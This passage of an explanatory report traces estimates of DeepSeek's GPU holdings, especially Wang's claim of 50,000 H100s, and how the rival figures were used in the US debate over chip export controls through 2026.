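| Patel's post on X | November 2024 | Hopper, mix not given | Over 50,000 | Unknown | None given |
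| DeepSeek, on the V3 training run | December 2024 | H800 | 2,048 | 2,048 | Company's statement |
| Wang | 23 January 2025 | H100 | About 50,000 | 50,000 | "My understanding" |
| Patel and colleagues | 31 January 2025 | 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, the rest H20s | About 50,000 | About 24,500 | SemiAnalysis's paid model |
| Patel, as reported by CSET | February 2025 | Half H100, half H800 | At least 20,000 | At least 20,000 | None given |
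| DeepSeek, on serving users | February 2025 | H800 | 2,224 at peak | 2,224 | Company's statistics |
| Liang, in the transcript that Huxiu published | 20 May 2026 | "H-equivalent" | About 20,000, most of them new | About 20,000, if "H" means H100 | Founder's remark, unconfirmed |

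## How was the claim used in the dispute over export controls?

Wang's claim would have mattered a good deal in the dispute over export controls, but the main participants soon settled on a different estimate. When they cited 50,000 chips, they usually meant SemiAnalysis's figure for a mix of GPUs, most of which DeepSeek could have bought legally.

The dispute intensified because of R1, which DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. A week later, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in one day, which TechSpot called a record. Many commentators in the United States and China concluded that the controls had failed, according to Gregory Allen's CSIS paper *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

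Wang's claim gave supporters of the export controls a way to explain R1. The controls looked futile if DeepSeek had matched the American labs with a couple of thousand legal chips, since no rule could keep so few chips out of China. If it instead had 50,000 H100s, the controls might still be worth having, but supporters had to admit that the United States was enforcing them very badly.

### The case for stricter enforcement

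The House Select Committee on China published a bipartisan report on DeepSeek on 16 April 2025. In its press release, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), the committee said DeepSeek had reportedly used over 60,000 Nvidia chips to develop its AI and might have got them by circumventing export controls.

*US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* (Huot-Marchand, 2025) shows that the committee took its figure of 60,000 chips from SemiAnalysis, not from Wang. The figure combines 50,000 Hopper chips with High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s. The press release used it loosely. SemiAnalysis was describing a whole fleet, not only the chips that DeepSeek used to develop its AI. The press release also cast suspicion on all 60,000 chips, although SemiAnalysis's breakdown implies illegal shipment to China only for the 10,000 H100s.

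In the report itself, the committee wrote that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that the US "currently" restricted. This was true, but the H20 had become restricted only a week earlier, when the Trump administration told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the chip to China.

Even 10,000 smuggled H100s, worth around $300 million with their servers, would be a serious failure and enough to justify stricter enforcement. The committee asked for rewards for whistleblowers, limits on the remote use of American chips in foreign data centres, and more money for the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls. Wang's number would make the failure five times as large, and make it harder to believe that more staff and better tips could fix the problem.

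### The case that the controls came late

Allen blamed the rules more than their enforcement. In the CSIS paper, he argued that DeepSeek's success largely reflected the flawed controls of October 2022, which let Nvidia sell H800s to China for a year. He cited reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling in that period, because the legal chips were good enough.

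In his testimony to Congress, Allen saw some merit in the view that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI. But he rejected the claim that DeepSeek had shown that labs could do without huge numbers of advanced chips. He argued that labs spend what they save on making better models. If a new method halves the cost of training, a lab with 100,000 chips can use it too, and will still be ahead of a lab with 10,000.

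Heim and Huang, two policy researchers, made a similar argument about timing when they wrote about DeepSeek in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025. They dated the first real restrictions to October 2023. They argued that because chips last for years, Chinese labs were still running data centres full of chips bought before that date. The controls would start to hurt the labs when those data centres needed upgrading or expanding. American companies were already building data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips, while the Chinese ones had tens of thousands.

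They also expected the controls to hurt the Chinese AI industry as a whole more than any single training run. They wrote that AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power to serve users, and that a lab short of chips for this also has fewer for producing training data and testing ideas.

Heim and Huang gave another version of the number, writing that DeepSeek "reportedly maintains a 50,000 H800 cluster". That would support their argument, because DeepSeek could have bought all of those chips legally before October 2023. It is probably another garbled version of the SemiAnalysis total, which includes only about 10,000 H800s. Their argument also holds with 10,000, since V3's training run needed only 2,048. It would not hold with Wang's version, in which DeepSeek had got most of its computing power despite the ban.

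### Amodei's correction

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI lab Anthropic, had called for stronger controls a few weeks before the DeepSeek panic. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so like Wang's customers it had a commercial interest in the question. In his late January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that according to reports DeepSeek "actually had 50,000 Hopper generation chips", but warned that "we can't be certain it is true".

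In a footnote, Amodei wrote that the number he had given in some interviews, "50,000 H100's", was "a subtly incorrect summary of the reporting". He explained that the H100 was by far the best-known Hopper chip, and he had assumed that the reports meant that one.

Amodei, who heads a leading AI lab and knows far more about chips than most people, turned "50,000 Hopper" into "50,000 H100s" at about the same time as Wang made his claim. This is the best available evidence for the theory that Wang innocently misread Dylan Patel's post. It doesn't prove that he did, and Amodei could have picked up the mistake from Wang.

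Amodei then argued that DeepSeek did not show that the controls had failed. He didn't think they were meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. He wrote that a company can hide $1 billion of purchases, but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he thought well-enforced controls could stop China from getting that many.

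Amodei thought the correction "doesn't change the situation much", but it matters in two ways. First, it affects his estimate that DeepSeek's fleet was within a factor of two or three of what the big American companies had. That estimate compares numbers of chips. In computing speed, the fleet that SemiAnalysis described came to only about a quarter of xAI's 100,000-chip cluster, so DeepSeek would have had less computing power for training than Amodei suggested.

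The correction also affects Amodei's evidence that the controls were working. He pointed out that DeepSeek reportedly had a mixture of chips, some legal, some bought before a ban and some probably smuggled. Without effective controls, he wrote, it would probably have had "a full fleet of top-of-the-line H100's". Wang said it did have such a fleet, and if he was right, the controls were failing by Amodei's own test.

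### The case that scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Ben Thompson, by contrast, thought that DeepSeek's chips were legal and that the limits of the H800 had driven its engineers to be so efficient. The controls would then have backfired by pushing a Chinese lab to find cheaper methods. The strongest evidence for this is V3's elaborate workarounds for slow links between chips.

Thompson's argument depends on DeepSeek's chips having been both legal and scarce. A fleet of 50,000 mostly legal Hopper chips would meet the first condition but not obviously the second. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations and credited very talented engineers. Heim and Huang suggested that DeepSeek may have needed many chips to become efficient, because a lab finds efficient methods by trying many that don't work.

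If Liang's figures in the 2026 transcript are right, DeepSeek had fewer chips than any of these writers assumed, which supports Thompson's argument. But scarcity explains V3's workarounds better than it explains the model's use of 8-bit numbers. Using them saves money on any chip that supports them, which would have appealed to American labs too. Heim and Huang quote Liang describing the shortage as a handicap: "Our problem has never been funding; it's the embargo on high-end chips."

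In a January 2026 letter to the Commerce Secretary, John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited internal Nvidia records showing that Nvidia staff had given DeepSeek extensive technical support (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). According to Moolenaar, this support let DeepSeek get nearly the best performance in the world out of H800s. He also quoted a line from the records, according to which V3 needed "only 2.788M H800 GPU hours".

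The same words appear in the summary of DeepSeek's own V3 report, so Nvidia's staff may just have copied them rather than independently confirmed that V3 ran on H800s. Nine months earlier, the committee had stressed banned chips, but in the letter its chairman complained that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek do so well with H800s. That complaint makes sense only if DeepSeek's account of the V3 run was roughly true.

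### Nvidia's case against the controls

Nvidia mainly argued that the controls cost American companies sales and helped their Chinese rivals. In April 2025, the company said the H20 licence requirement alone would cost it $5.5 billion in one quarter. A year later Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued that if Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei and others would have less reason to try harder to catch up.

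There is some evidence for this. Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about making advanced chips in China had eased, and predicted that the country would be more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. Experts told the news agency AFP in late 2026 that tighter restrictions were reducing Chinese access to chips in the short term while giving Beijing another reason to develop its own (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs*, 2026).

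But when the United States did allow sales of a powerful chip, the H200, Beijing restricted imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. A government that holds back chips its own companies need will probably support Huawei whatever Washington does. Nvidia's defenders could reply that Beijing had learned from years of controls not to depend on American suppliers.

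Wang's claim did not help Nvidia's argument against export controls, which works best if DeepSeek succeeded with chips that Nvidia had sold legally. If DeepSeek had 50,000 illegal H100s, that would have been a reason to tighten the controls and question Nvidia's distributors.

### What US officials alleged

On two occasions, US officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to restricted chips. They published no evidence either time.

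In June 2025, a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, said that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to evade the export controls, but declined to say whether it had succeeded. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*, which carries the Reuters story, notes that Chinese companies could in most cases legally use such chips remotely, in data centres outside China. DeepSeek could therefore have had access to H100s without smuggling any.

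Three other anonymous sources said that DeepSeek had H100s it had acquired after the ban, but far fewer than the 50,000 that "the CEO of another AI startup" (Wang) had claimed on CNBC. Reuters could not verify the number.

This is the most direct published check on Wang's claim. It supports his claim that DeepSeek had banned H100s but contradicts his number. SemiAnalysis's figure of 10,000 would fit the sources' description, but so would a few hundred. It's also impossible to tell whether the three sources had seen records of the chips or were repeating someone else's estimate.

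Nvidia replied, "Our review indicates that DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100." Nvidia went further than it had in its January statement by naming the chip and saying that DeepSeek had acquired it lawfully. But Nvidia did not publish the review, and it may not have been able to trace chips that DeepSeek got through other companies.

The second allegation came on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond.

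The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove the technical signs of American chips from the model. Researchers later found traces of Blackwell chips in V4, so if DeepSeek tried to remove the signs, it did not remove all of them. The traces support the official's claim about the type of chip, but not about where the chips were.

Former Biden administration officials used the allegation that DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwell chips to argue against selling any chips to China. Chris McGuire told Reuters that companies which broke the export controls could not be expected to honour conditions on military use. Saif Khan said that DeepSeek's reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how few good chips China could make, so approved sales of H200s would be "a lifeline". Neither argument depended on how many GPUs DeepSeek had in 2025.

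### How the rules changed

The Trump administration changed its policy during this period. It restricted the H20 in April 2025, then reversed itself in July, saying it would grant licences. In December, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200 but kept the ban on Blackwell, The Edge Singapore reported.

The H200 is a Hopper chip with the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Less than a year after Wang said that DeepSeek couldn't talk about its H100s, the US government had agreed in principle to let approved Chinese companies buy the better H200.

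At Davos in January 2026, Amodei compared the decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. According to IBTimes UK, he said that Chinese companies like DeepSeek had themselves blamed a lack of Nvidia chips for falling behind. This repeated the earlier argument about timing, with another year of evidence. Liang's complaint to investors in May 2026 about a shortage of computing power also fits that argument.

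The first H200s reached China only in August, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, and by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each. Washington had approved far more chips than Beijing had. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives a US total about 18 times the 50,000 chips in Wang's claim, though many of the approved chips never reached the mainland.

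Policy then tightened quickly. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over possible export violations. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access, which the House committee had asked for in April 2025. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that foreign data centres serving Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips. Sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion, including Singapore and Malaysia, also need additional licences. The next day, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. The company did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

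On 29 November, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said that the government would tighten controls further if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Bloomberg, *US to Tighten Controls If Chips Reached China, Hassett Says*, 2026). In February, an official had told Reuters, without any such qualification, that DeepSeek had trained a model on them, so the standard of proof seems to have varied even within the administration. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who expected new limits to constrain computing power somewhat but also speed up the move to Chinese chips.

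### Do the later signs support Wang?

The Blackwell traces, the February 2026 allegation and Liang's remark about noncompliant cards all make it more likely that DeepSeek has at some point used chips it was not supposed to have. They do not confirm Wang's claim, which was about H100s that DeepSeek supposedly already had. Nvidia had only recently begun shipping Blackwell chips when he spoke.

If DeepSeek was willing to break the rules in 2026, as the later signs suggest, it was probably more willing to do so in 2024 than its public statements suggested. But for Wang's claim to be true, DeepSeek would also have had to acquire most of the 50,000 H100s in about 15 months, because until October 2023 it could legally buy H800s that computed just as fast and had little reason to risk buying H100s. The chips would have cost roughly $1.5 billion including servers, or nearly four years of High-Flyer's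 estimated income.

The June 2025 allegations are more relevant because they concern the H100 and came only five months after the interview. In them, Reuters' sources also said that Wang's number was far too high.
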